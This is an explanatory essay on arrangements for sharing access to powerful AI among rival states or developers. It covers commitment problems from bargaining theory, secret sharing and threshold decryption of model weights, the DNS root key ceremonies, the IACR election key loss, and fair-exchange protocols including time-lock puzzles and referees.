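# Sharing access to powerful AI among parties that do not trust each other

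## Why going first matters when no party trusts the others

Some proposals for sharing access to powerful AI would let parties that do not trust each other, such as rival governments, competing developers or blocs of allies, use the same advanced system, either together or in an agreed order. Cryptographers, chip engineers and arms control researchers have all contributed designs. They share a fear that whoever first obtains a very capable system may use its head start, the period before the others can match it, to put them at a lasting disadvantage.

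A head start could matter more in AI than in most technologies because AI may help its developers extend their lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering for new AI systems, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. That lead could eventually become a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder get its way in every domain of power indefinitely. Researchers dispute whether any AI system could confer such an advantage, but Patell and Guest think that a government's belief that a rival is close to one could by itself raise the risk of a preventive attack.

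### Weights, training and keys

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, a developer runs enormous numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading model built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

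Running a finished model, called inference, is separate from training it. The chips apply the weights to a new input without changing them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without having paid to train it, and can also train it further to change how it behaves.

A model's weights are computer files, so their owner can encrypt them, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. A developer could leave an encrypted model on a rival's computers, and the rival could not read the weights until the developer released the key. But encryption protects only the stored file. To run a model in the ordinary way, a computer has to hold the unscrambled weights in its memory, and anyone who manages to read them there can keep a copy that will still work if the key is later changed.

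That copy cannot be recalled. If a developer has posted weights for download, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. But anyone who saved the file can still run it or post it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. Much the same is true of a single copy given privately to one rival. The recipient may promise to delete it, but a hidden duplicate works as well as the original. A state that returns weights may therefore have given up nothing, unlike one that returns a hostage or a strip of territory.

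### What a party gets when it gets access

Two parties can both have "access" to a model on very different terms. The most limited form is permission to put questions to a model that runs on someone else's machines, through either a chat page or an API, which lets other software send requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the host can alter the safety filters, monitor use, withdraw a customer's access or shut the whole system down. A foreign ministry that used such a service would depend on the host's goodwill every day.

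Even so, a customer who collects enough answers from a hosted model can reproduce part of what it does through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot by itself push beyond the best existing models, since it needs a teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities even when the teacher's weights are secret.

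A sealed copy is a stronger form of access. The model runs on the party's own premises, inside hardware that lets the party use the weights without reading them. Having the copy on site helps the party in a crisis, although the design may still let the host switch it off. The arrangement depends on the hardware keeping the weights secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that cheating on a rule about large-scale AI development would mean tampering with a great many chips, whereas smuggling a model out may take only one compromised device.

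A party that holds the weights themselves can run the model, modify it, remove its safeguards and pass it on without anyone's permission, so long as it has the chips. It may still not know how to build the next model, because developers who publish weights commonly keep back the training data and code, and the recipient does not gain their experienced staff.

A veto lets its holder stop other parties from using or changing a system, but gives the holder no capability. Aarne and Petrie, for example, consider shared rules for AI chips that change only when designated approvers consent. A state that mainly fears being dominated might settle for a veto and no use of the model, but a company afraid of losing its customers would find that inadequate.

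### The commitment problem

A party about to pull ahead in AI has good reason to calm its rivals by promising to share access, because it is still vulnerable to sabotage or attack until it has the lead. But it would have to keep that promise after taking the lead, when it no longer has the same reason to share.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement, roughly in line with the likely result of the fighting, that both would prefer. Fearon gives two reasons why reasonable governments sometimes fail to reach it. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is that nothing will hold one of the parties to the settlement later, which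 can prevent agreement even when nobody is hiding anything.

Fearon modelled two states, one of which will have a better chance of winning a war next period than it has now. It will then be able to demand more, and its rival will give in because it is less likely to win a fight. The rival foresees this and attacks at once if its expected decline is large compared with what a war would cost it. Fearon's declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", and it need not expect an invasion or think badly of the other side. Both governments in the model understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. The lack of trust comes from the stronger position one of them will soon hold.

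Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism runs through several apparently different causes of war, and put a limit on what a rising party can credibly offer. It can hand over everything at stake today. For tomorrow it can offer only what would be left after it had taken what it could then win by force, because nobody would believe it if it offered more. If the two together come to less than the declining party can secure by fighting now, that party fights. In the simplest case, suppose war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the parties are dividing, and the rising party's probability of winning is about to go up by *D*. A declining party that cares enough about the future will then fight if

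*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a tenth of the value, a rise of a little over eleven percentage points is enough.

In an example with invented numbers, two parties have 100 units of bargaining value between them, a rough measure of how far each can get its way. The lagging party holds 40 and expects to hold 10 after its rival's new AI system arrives. Striking now would prevent its rival's lead and preserve the 40, less the 15 it would lose by striking.

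| What happens | What the lagging party ends up with |
|---|---|
| It waits, and the rival's lead arrives | 10 |
| It strikes now | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| The rival makes a binding promise of 30 | 30 |

Without a binding promise, the lagging party strikes, because striking leaves it with 25 units and waiting leaves it with 10. It would have accepted 30, which would have left the rival with 70, compared with at most 60 after a strike. Any binding figure between 25 and 40 would have suited both. The deal fails because, once the rival has the lead, it can hold the other party to 10 and gain 20 by breaking its word. If the lagging party lost more than 30 units by striking, or stood to lose fewer than 15 to the new system, it would do better to wait.

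In ordinary diplomacy, governments often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again. Fearon compares a harder case to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would put rivals in much the same position. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, but they also think the risks of a race mean the United States and China would be better off cooperating.

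Patell and Guest add two difficulties for a leader that tries to reassure others. A penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but trivial to a country that powerful AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And the people who make the promise may leave office, or change their minds when they find that they can dominate everyone else. But Patell and Guest think that a partly believable promise could still be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course for one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. It may also expect to catch up.

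These models are best read as an account of why a state might want a preventive war, and they do not forecast whether it will start one. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and a Russian promise of future moderation in the Balkans would have been pointless because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon says this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts large and fast enough to fit the theory are exceedingly rare. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why AI might not lead to a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which Fearon has argued countermeasures could protect even against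 superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

Two possible remedies follow from these arguments. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. European powers did something similar when one of them gained territory and allowed the others compensating gains. Powell's analogy is binding arbitration, which spares two litigants the cost of a trial as long as the loser is bound by the result. Some schemes for shared access to AI reduce the shift in power by giving the lagging party the same capability. Others try to ensure that the leader's promise holds without relying on the leader to keep it, for example by leaving the weights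 in escrow with a third party.

Giving capability away is risky because capability is itself a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon later found that bargaining over such territory need not end in war if the parties can trade it in small enough pieces. The danger comes when even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the military odds. Handing over a complete set of model weights looks much more like this second case, because the weights work at once and nobody can take them back.

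### Five questions about any scheme

A party deciding whether to rely on a scheme for shared access would want answers to five questions.

1. Who moves last? In most exchanges somebody acts after the others have already given up what they had to give. That party is placed like the leader in the example, free to take the benefit and skip the payment.

2. Who can stop it? If any single party can, it can prevent abuse, but it can also hold everyone else's legitimate use to ransom. If nobody can, then the parties have no protection once the system is running.

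3. What happens if a party leaves? Cryptographers call an early exit an abort. The scheme might freeze, continue with the remaining members, or let the deserter walk off with a working model. Powell's arbitration has little to offer if the loser can simply refuse to comply.

4. What could somebody have copied beforehand? Whoever trained the model had readable weights before any sharing began, and a lock fitted afterwards does nothing to a duplicate made earlier. Thieves are a further possibility. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

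5. Does access stay current as models improve? According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced models that anyone can download tend to trail the best private ones by only several months. Several months may be all the head start a leader needs, and a party with full rights to last year's model could still be facing a rival that has this year's.

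## Splitting the key to a model

A developer that wants to limit its own control over a model can encrypt the weights, give every party the encrypted file, and divide the key among them so that nobody can decrypt the file alone. Dividing the key is much easier than dividing the weights, because the key is typically 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file, while each share of the weights would be about as big as the model.

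The standard way of dividing a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which opens with an example. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses simple algebra instead of locks, and each person holds a single number.

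### Dividing a secret among three parties

It takes two points to determine a straight line. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, anyone who knows two points on the line can find the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The dealer, who divides the secret, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Party 1 receives *f*(1) = 10. Party 2 receives *f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and Party 3 receives *f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

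Parties 1 and 2 can now pool their shares. The line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, so its slope is 3 modulo 11, and one step back from 10 is 7. Parties 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 2 gives −4, which is again 7. Parties 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and the line changes by −5 between them, or 6 modulo 11, so they also get a slope of 3.

Party 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at its first step. Any secret is compatible with that:

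| If the secret were | The slope would be | Party 2 would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose among the eleven slopes at random, Party 1 has no reason to favour one secret over another, and a faster computer would not help. Cutting the key into three pieces would be much less secure, since anyone holding one piece would have less of the key left to guess.

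To require a larger quorum, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. Three points fix a parabola, and in general *k* points fix a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use a prime far larger than 11, because the prime has to exceed the secret.

### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine would accept any three executives' cards, rebuild the signing key from them, sign, and destroy the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so rivals would have to trust whoever built it. If the parties instead read out their shares in turn, whoever goes last can learn the key and keep it from the others.

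With threshold decryption, the parties never have to reassemble the key. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), defines a threshold scheme as one in which the parties jointly carry out an operation such as decryption while the key stays divided among them. In a common version, each party applies its share of the key to the encrypted message and publishes the result.

In the small example, the secret for Parties 1 and 2 equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Suppose that opening a message means raising 9 to the power of the secret, modulo 23. Party 1 publishes 9¹⁰, which is 18, and Party 2 publishes 9², which is 12. Anyone can then square 18 and divide by 12, modulo 23, to get 4. This equals 9⁷, yet neither party has disclosed its share and nobody has calculated the 7. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer cannot feasibly work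 back from the published results to the shares.

The parties can generate the key jointly, so that no dealer ever knows it. But threshold decryption protects only the key. If the parties decrypt a model, somebody still ends up with readable weights. Threshold decryption does let the parties decrypt one file without giving anyone the power to decrypt other files encrypted under the same key.

These methods are still maturing. NIST issued its final call for threshold schemes in January 2026 to build up public reference material, and scheduled 24 preview talks on prospective submissions for that autumn. Versions based on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers, are less convenient. An abstract by Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), circulated by the cryptographers' association IACR, lists drawbacks of existing versions, such as decryption shares that become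 very large as the number of parties grows.

### False shares and stolen shares

Shamir's scheme works only if the dealer hands out points on the same line. A developer acting in bad faith could give its rivals unrelated numbers, and they would not find out until they tried to open the file. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares at the start. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a version by the cryptographer Feldman that works with the same toy numbers. The dealer keeps 7 and 3 secret but publishes 2⁷ and 2³, which are 13 and 8 modulo 23. Party 3, whose share is 5, works out 2⁵ = 9 and compares it with 13 × 8³, which is also 9. If the dealer had sent a false share of 6, Party 3 would have got 18 and known that something was wrong. The parties can use the same test when they recover the key, to catch anyone who offers a fake share.

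Feldman's version leaks a little information about the secret, and Herzberg and colleagues point to an alternative by Pedersen that does not. Both versions show only that the shares are consistent with each other. A developer could split a key correctly and still use it to encrypt a weaker model than the one it promised. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe this as the edit problem, in which the recipient of a model cannot tell whether its owner altered it before sending it.

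A thief can also collect shares slowly. If a key has to stay secret for five years, the thief has five years to steal enough of them. Herzberg and colleagues proposed that the holders regularly replace their shares, without changing the secret, by adding a random line that passes through zero. Adding 5*x* to the earlier example changes the three shares from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 9. The secret is still 7, but a thief who stole Party 1's share before the change and Party 2's after it would calculate 8. In the full protocol every holder contributes a random line, so nobody knows the total adjustment. If the holders replace their shares every week, the thief has only one week to steal enough of them. If enough good shares survive, the holders can also rebuild a lost share for its owner without seeing it themselves.

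The protocol assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period, and that honest holders erase their old shares. Rival governments cannot prove that they have erased theirs. Since refreshing does not change the secret, a quorum of members who all kept last year's shares could still combine them. Refreshing therefore protects better against outsiders who steal shares than against the members. Shamir similarly noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can no longer get at it. The remaining members can make that share useless by refreshing their own without the person who left, but only if enough of them destroy their old shares.

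### Choosing the quorum

In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* parties can open the file, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the rest by withholding their shares. The file stays readable as long as the parties lose at most *n* − *k* shares.

| Quorum | Parties needed to open | Parties needed to block | Losses it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
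| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In a group of *n* members with one share each, the number needed to open the model and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1. A group of fixed size can therefore make collusion harder only by making obstruction easier. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto and means that the key cannot be recovered if a single share is lost. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that individual vetoes could paralyse them. For storing a key, Shamir suggested *n* = 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number of shares needed to recover it. With 4 of 7, for example, the key can still be recovered if three shares are lost, and a thief who steals three shares cannot reconstruct it.

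Such counts assume that the members act independently. If three of seven members are close allies, they can act alone under a 3-of-7 rule and block the others under a 5-of-7 rule. Shamir also allowed for members to hold unequal numbers of shares. In the company example, the president might hold three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so that the president could sign alone. Alliances and unequal shares also matter for the proposal to divide encrypted weights among the founding states of a joint project, and for schemes in which a quorum signs new rules for AI chips.

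Whether splitting the key solves the commitment problem depends mainly on whether the others can open the file without the leader. If they can, the leader cannot go back on its promise once it has pulled ahead, but they can also open the file immediately, which makes the arrangement close to an outright gift. If they need the leader's share, the leader can refuse to provide it when the time comes. Neutral parties could hold the deciding shares, though the others would then be relying on their judgement. The mathematics sets how many shares are needed to open the file, but it cannot be used to check whether the agreed conditions for opening it have been met.

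### The key to the internet's root

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that computers use to look up the internet address for a name. Digital signatures protect it from forgery, and the checks on those signatures lead back to one key for the root, the top of the directory. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, which manages the root, sets two thresholds. Three of seven outside officers must take part to activate a device that holds the key, and five of seven other people must contribute their shares to recover the separate key that protects the backups.

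Only the second arrangement divides a secret among people in different places. Each officer has a smart card, but according to RIPE's slides for European network operators (2020), the cards stay in deposit boxes inside the secure facility and the officers take home only the mechanical keys to the boxes. IANA's policy prints the PIN for all the cards, 11223344. Safes, witnesses and the device itself protect the key. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

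The seven people who hold recovery shares must prove every year that they still have them. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists holders from China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States. Holders cannot be affiliated with ICANN, which oversees the system, or with the two organisations that help run the root.

The ceremonies take place about every three months, and they ran for ten years without serious trouble. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) recounts that a safe then failed to open the day before the February 2020 ceremony, and it took about 20 hours of drilling to get in. In April the pandemic kept the officers at home. IANA considered having the officers send in their keys or drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present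 would "shatter confidence" in them. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, ICANN's board also considered suspending the signing of the root, which it thought could cause widespread outages.

Four officers sent their box keys to IANA staff, who stood in for them while they watched online. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* stresses that the keys went to different members of staff. But these staff were colleagues, and the rule requires only three officers, so for one day the organisation's own staff could form the quorum that exists to check it. The officers consented and the public could watch, but two hostile governments might well have preferred to let the system stop.

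The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, and IANA revised its rules to allow signing further ahead in an emergency. IANA did not change the thresholds, which were still three of seven and five of seven in the policy of October 2025. An earlier plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the root key itself among two or more separate operators. That would have suited rival states better than the present system, in which a single operator runs both facilities, both in the United States.

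### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had the opposite problem in 2025, when it chose three directors and four officers by encrypted online ballot. Three trustees held the keys, and all three had to take part before anyone could see the result. In a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association explained that requiring all three prevented any two from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

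Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so nobody could ever read the votes. Yung co-wrote the 1995 paper on refreshing and recovering shares, but recovery would not have helped here because, under a 3-of-3 rule, the other two trustees did not have enough information to rebuild his key. Each trustee in the voting system, Helios, generates a separate pair of keys, according to heise online's *WTF*, so this was not a Shamir split, but requiring all three trustees had the same effect.

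*Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that the association voided the election, moved to a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll (IACR, 2025). If one trustee lost a key again, the other two could still decrypt the result, but any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

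The mistake set some of the world's leading cryptographers back about a month. They could recover because the voters still knew how they wanted to vote. A consortium that lost the key to a model could start again only if somebody had kept a readable copy of the weights, which is what its members would most want to prevent.

### Where key splitting breaks down

Neither case involved an AI model. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that owners could make especially sensitive models available for research only when several parties approve. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shared governance of models as an open problem and describes many of the tools it surveys as hypothetical.

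The developer that trained the model is the hardest party to constrain. It had the unencrypted weights before the key existed, so it can secretly run its own copy while taking part in every key ceremony. Key splitting therefore cannot restrain the leading developer, though it can help others catch up.

Once a quorum has decrypted the weights, it loses control of them, which Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem. The DNS root avoids this problem because the key is used inside the device, which releases only signatures. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so the officers have to keep coming back and could refuse the next time. A consortium that decrypts a model in the ordinary way decides only once and cannot reverse its decision.

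A quorum can also act against everyone else. Under a 3-of-7 rule, three governments could meet privately, combine their shares and decrypt their own copy of the file. The other four would still have valid shares and couldn't tell that this had happened, because combining shares leaves no trace. The DNS ceremonies use tamper-evident bags, published scripts and a live video stream. These safeguards work because the key is supposed to stay in two known buildings, and they would be of little use if every party held a copy of the encrypted file.

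The key also opens only the version of the model that the developer encrypted. When the developer trains a better one, it has to decide again whether to lock it to the group's key, and by then it may be far enough ahead not to need the group. Replacing a key is also slow. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that IANA first planned its second change of root key for 2021. The pandemic delayed it, the hardware for one replacement key reached the end of its life, and IANA eventually scheduled the next key's first use for 11 October 2026. IANA can wait five years to replace the root key because the old one still does the same job, but a five-year-old AI model would be far less capable than a current one.

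## Opening a model to everyone at the same moment

Suppose two rivals each hold an encrypted copy of the same model and a different half of the key, and it is time to decrypt the model. One has to send its half first. The other can then decrypt the weights and gains nothing by replying. Agreeing that both will send at noon doesn't solve this, because either party can wait to see what arrives and then claim its own message got lost.

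In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a taxi passenger who tears a 100-euro note in two, gives the driver one half at the start and promises the other on arrival. The passenger has already given up the money and gains nothing by keeping the second half, so a driver who thinks the passenger is rational will make the trip. Half a key is much more tempting to withhold than half a banknote, because the party that withholds it gets sole use of the model.

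The rivals need a fair exchange, in which either both get what they were promised or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw also require timeliness, meaning that an honest party can always end the exchange without the other's help. Otherwise a rival could keep the honest party waiting for months, without the model and not free to make other plans.

### Why someone always sends last

Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties who might cheat cannot exchange signatures fairly by sending messages to each other, and the same argument applies to keys. Suppose they had a procedure that worked. One of them would be the first to receive enough to work out the other's half. Say this is Party B, on receiving the ninth message. Party A learned nothing from sending that message, so A still cannot work out B's half, and B can stop there. Rabin independently made much the same argument in 1981 about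 two people swapping secrets.

Adding more rounds does not help. If message 10 would give A the rest, B withholds it. If the parties add messages 11 and 12 to confirm message 10, either those messages contain something a party needs, and the sender can withhold them, or they contain nothing useful and can be left out.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that the result holds even if communications are good enough that every message arrives by a known deadline. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange in such a network requires at least one participant whom all the others trust beforehand.

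*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) works out how much a party can gain by quitting when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages. With fair exchange, the toss would be easy. Each party would pick 0 or 1 at random, they would swap choices, and a match would count as heads.

In Cleve's analysis, each party has a fallback answer at every stage, which is the result it would announce if the other stopped responding. Before they exchange any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so they cannot reliably match. By the end they must agree. Somewhere in between, one party's fallback starts to predict the other's, and that party can quit if its own fallback is a result it doesn't want. Cleve averaged the effect of 4*r* + 1 simple quitting strategies against a protocol with *r* rounds. If the two parties always agree when both are honest, at least one of these strategies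 shifts the probability of the honest party's result by 1/(8*r* + 2) or more, a bound that shrinks as rounds are added but never reaches zero. With ten rounds, that moves a 50% chance to at least 51.2%, and with a hundred rounds to at least 50.12%.

Cleve also described a protocol in which the parties toss *r* coins and take the majority. A party that quits can spoil only one coin, which can change the outcome only if the result is nearly tied. The bias is of order 1/√*r*, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

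Parties may not accept even a small chance of handing a rival sole possession of a powerful model, although a slightly biased coin is good enough for many other purposes. The scheme in *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* gives each party a security module and can make the chance of an unfair result as low as the parties like. But that chance is inversely proportional to the average number of rounds, so halving it requires twice as many rounds on average.

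Pagnia and Gärtner reached another impossibility result in 1999 without assuming that anybody cheats. In their setting, a computer may crash and a message may take arbitrarily long, so a party that hears nothing cannot tell whether the other has stopped or the network is slow. They showed that a method for fair exchange would also let computers in such a network agree on a single value (consensus), which earlier work had proved impossible. Fair exchange is not the harder problem in general, because Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, found that some ways of detecting crashes are enough for fair exchange but not consensus, and others are enough for consensus but not fair exchange. Governments with good communication lines and a firm deadline could largely avoid Pagnia and Gärtner's difficulty, but not Even and Yacobi's.

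A larger group can do better if most of its members are honest. Under a 4-of-7 rule, for example, four honest members can open the file for all seven by broadcasting their shares, whatever the other three do. But Cleve's bound applies to any number of parties once at least half of them may cheat, as Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*. It therefore always applies to two rivals, because one cheat is half the group.

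### Releasing the key bit by bit

*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) explains that the 1980 argument covers only protocols with one decisive message. That message takes the recipient from being unable to work out even a single bit (a 0 or a 1) of the signature to being able to work out all of it. Gradual release has no such message. The parties take turns disclosing one bit, and if someone quits, each party can search for the missing bits by trying every combination.

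Blum published an early version in *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys* (1983). It depended on specific assumptions about number theory, and Even and colleagues report that one of these had already turned out to be false. Their contract-signing protocol needs only secure encryption of a general kind.

A party could cheat by sending wrong bits. To prevent this, each party in their protocol starts with pairs of secrets, and both secrets from any one pair count as that party's signature. A technique called oblivious transfer lets the other party read one secret from each pair without the sender learning which. The two then disclose all their secrets bit by bit, and each checks the bits it receives against the secrets it has already read. A cheat would have to guess, for every pair, which secret the other party cannot check. With twenty pairs, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in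 a million.

If one party stops after receiving a bit but before sending one back, the other has twice as much searching left to do as the party that stopped. Even and colleagues accept that difference. They also assume that both parties have roughly equal computing power, which may not be true of rival AI programmes.

Each missing bit doubles the number of keys to try. A party with sixteen times the computing power can therefore guess four more missing bits in the same time, because 2⁴ = 16. Suppose, with invented speeds, that the weaker party can test a trillion keys a second and the stronger one sixteen trillion. A search of every possible key would take:

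| Bits still missing | Weaker party | Stronger party |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 56 | 20 hours | 75 minutes |
| 60 | 13 days | 20 hours |
| 66 | 2.3 years | 53 days |

If the stronger party quits with 60 bits missing on each side, it has the key within a day, while its rival waits nearly two weeks. If it quits with 66 bits missing, it waits almost two months and then has the model to itself for more than two years. Its head start is fifteen times its own wait in both cases, so a cheat willing to wait gains more by quitting earlier. If it also withheld the last bit it owed, its head start would be thirty-one times its wait.

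### Locks that take time to open

The stronger party has this advantage because it can divide the guessing among all the machines it owns. In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed a task that cannot be divided this way. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number, and repeats this a set number of times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand machines are hardly faster than one.

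For example, a puzzle might start with 2 and require six squarings, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Six squarings raise 2 to the power 64, and subtracting multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent doesn't change the remainder here, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the number used in place of 77 has hundreds of digits, and only the setter knows its factors. The setter can compute the answer and use it to mask a key in moments, but everyone else has to do the squarings to recover the key.

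Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind in 1999. He called it LCS35, after the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to last about 35 years. Solving it required almost 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019, about fifteen years early, after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A second team, using specially programmed chips, finished a few weeks later and needed only about two months.

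Fabrot's calculation took far less than 35 years partly because a puzzle fixes only the amount of work, and the time is counted from when somebody starts. Rivest had to guess how fast computers would become. The second team's chips did the same work about twenty times as fast as Fabrot's desktop, so rivals who received the same puzzle on the same day could still open it months or years apart. A rival would need a faster machine to gain much of a lead, since adding more machines would help little.

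Boneh and Naor (2000) used repeated squaring to improve gradual release. Their *Timed Commitments* describes a sealed value that the recipient can force open, with enough computation, if the sender refuses to open it. The two parties exchange sealed signatures, prove that forcing them open would reveal the real signatures, and then reduce the remaining computation in stages. If one party quits, both need a comparable amount of time to finish, even if one has many more machines. The method assumes that neither can square much faster than the other. It suits signatures better than models, because anyone can check whether a signature is valid.

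### A referee for disputes

A third party that everyone trusts makes fair exchange simple. Both sides send it what they owe, and it forwards the items once it has both. Parties who dislike having a permanent custodian can keep the third party in reserve, an approach Asokan, Schunter and Waidner called optimistic in 1997. In a later design by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, the third party acts only if somebody cheats or crashes, and either side can force a timely end to the exchange without the other's cooperation.

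Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, describe a version for online shopping:

1. The vendor encrypts the product with a new key, encrypts that key so that only the referee can read it, and signs a description of the product together with both.
2. The customer receives all of this, checks the signature and pays.
3. The vendor sends the key.
4. If the key does not arrive, the customer takes the signed package to the referee, who decrypts the key.

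The referee does nothing in an ordinary sale and does not have to store the product. But if the vendor has encrypted rubbish, according to Pagnia and colleagues, the referee can prove who cheated but cannot produce the missing product, and fairness depends on a further remedy such as a lawsuit. They rank compensation below delivery in each part of their scale of fairness, because the customer wanted the product. If cheated in this way, a government that had made concessions in return for access to a model would likewise have proof of bad faith, but not the model. Undoing the exchange would not work either, because nobody can cancel a set of weights. A referee can cancel a payment or a ticket, so Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first.

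Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a player who waits before calling the referee gives the opponent an advantage. For a while, the opponent alone can decide whether the deal goes through. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a seller who signs an offer that the buyer can accept on any future date. The seller cannot sell the property to anyone else and never knows whether they still own it. A state in the same position might have to plan both for its rival taking up the model and for its rival declining it.

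Rival states that cannot agree on one referee could appoint several, but those referees would have to coordinate, even during a crisis in which their governments had stopped cooperating. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) proves that using several referees cannot meaningfully work if they do not communicate. One might release an item to the first party while another lets the second party cancel. Pagnia and colleagues think that a referee must at least keep its records through a crash and eventually answer every request.

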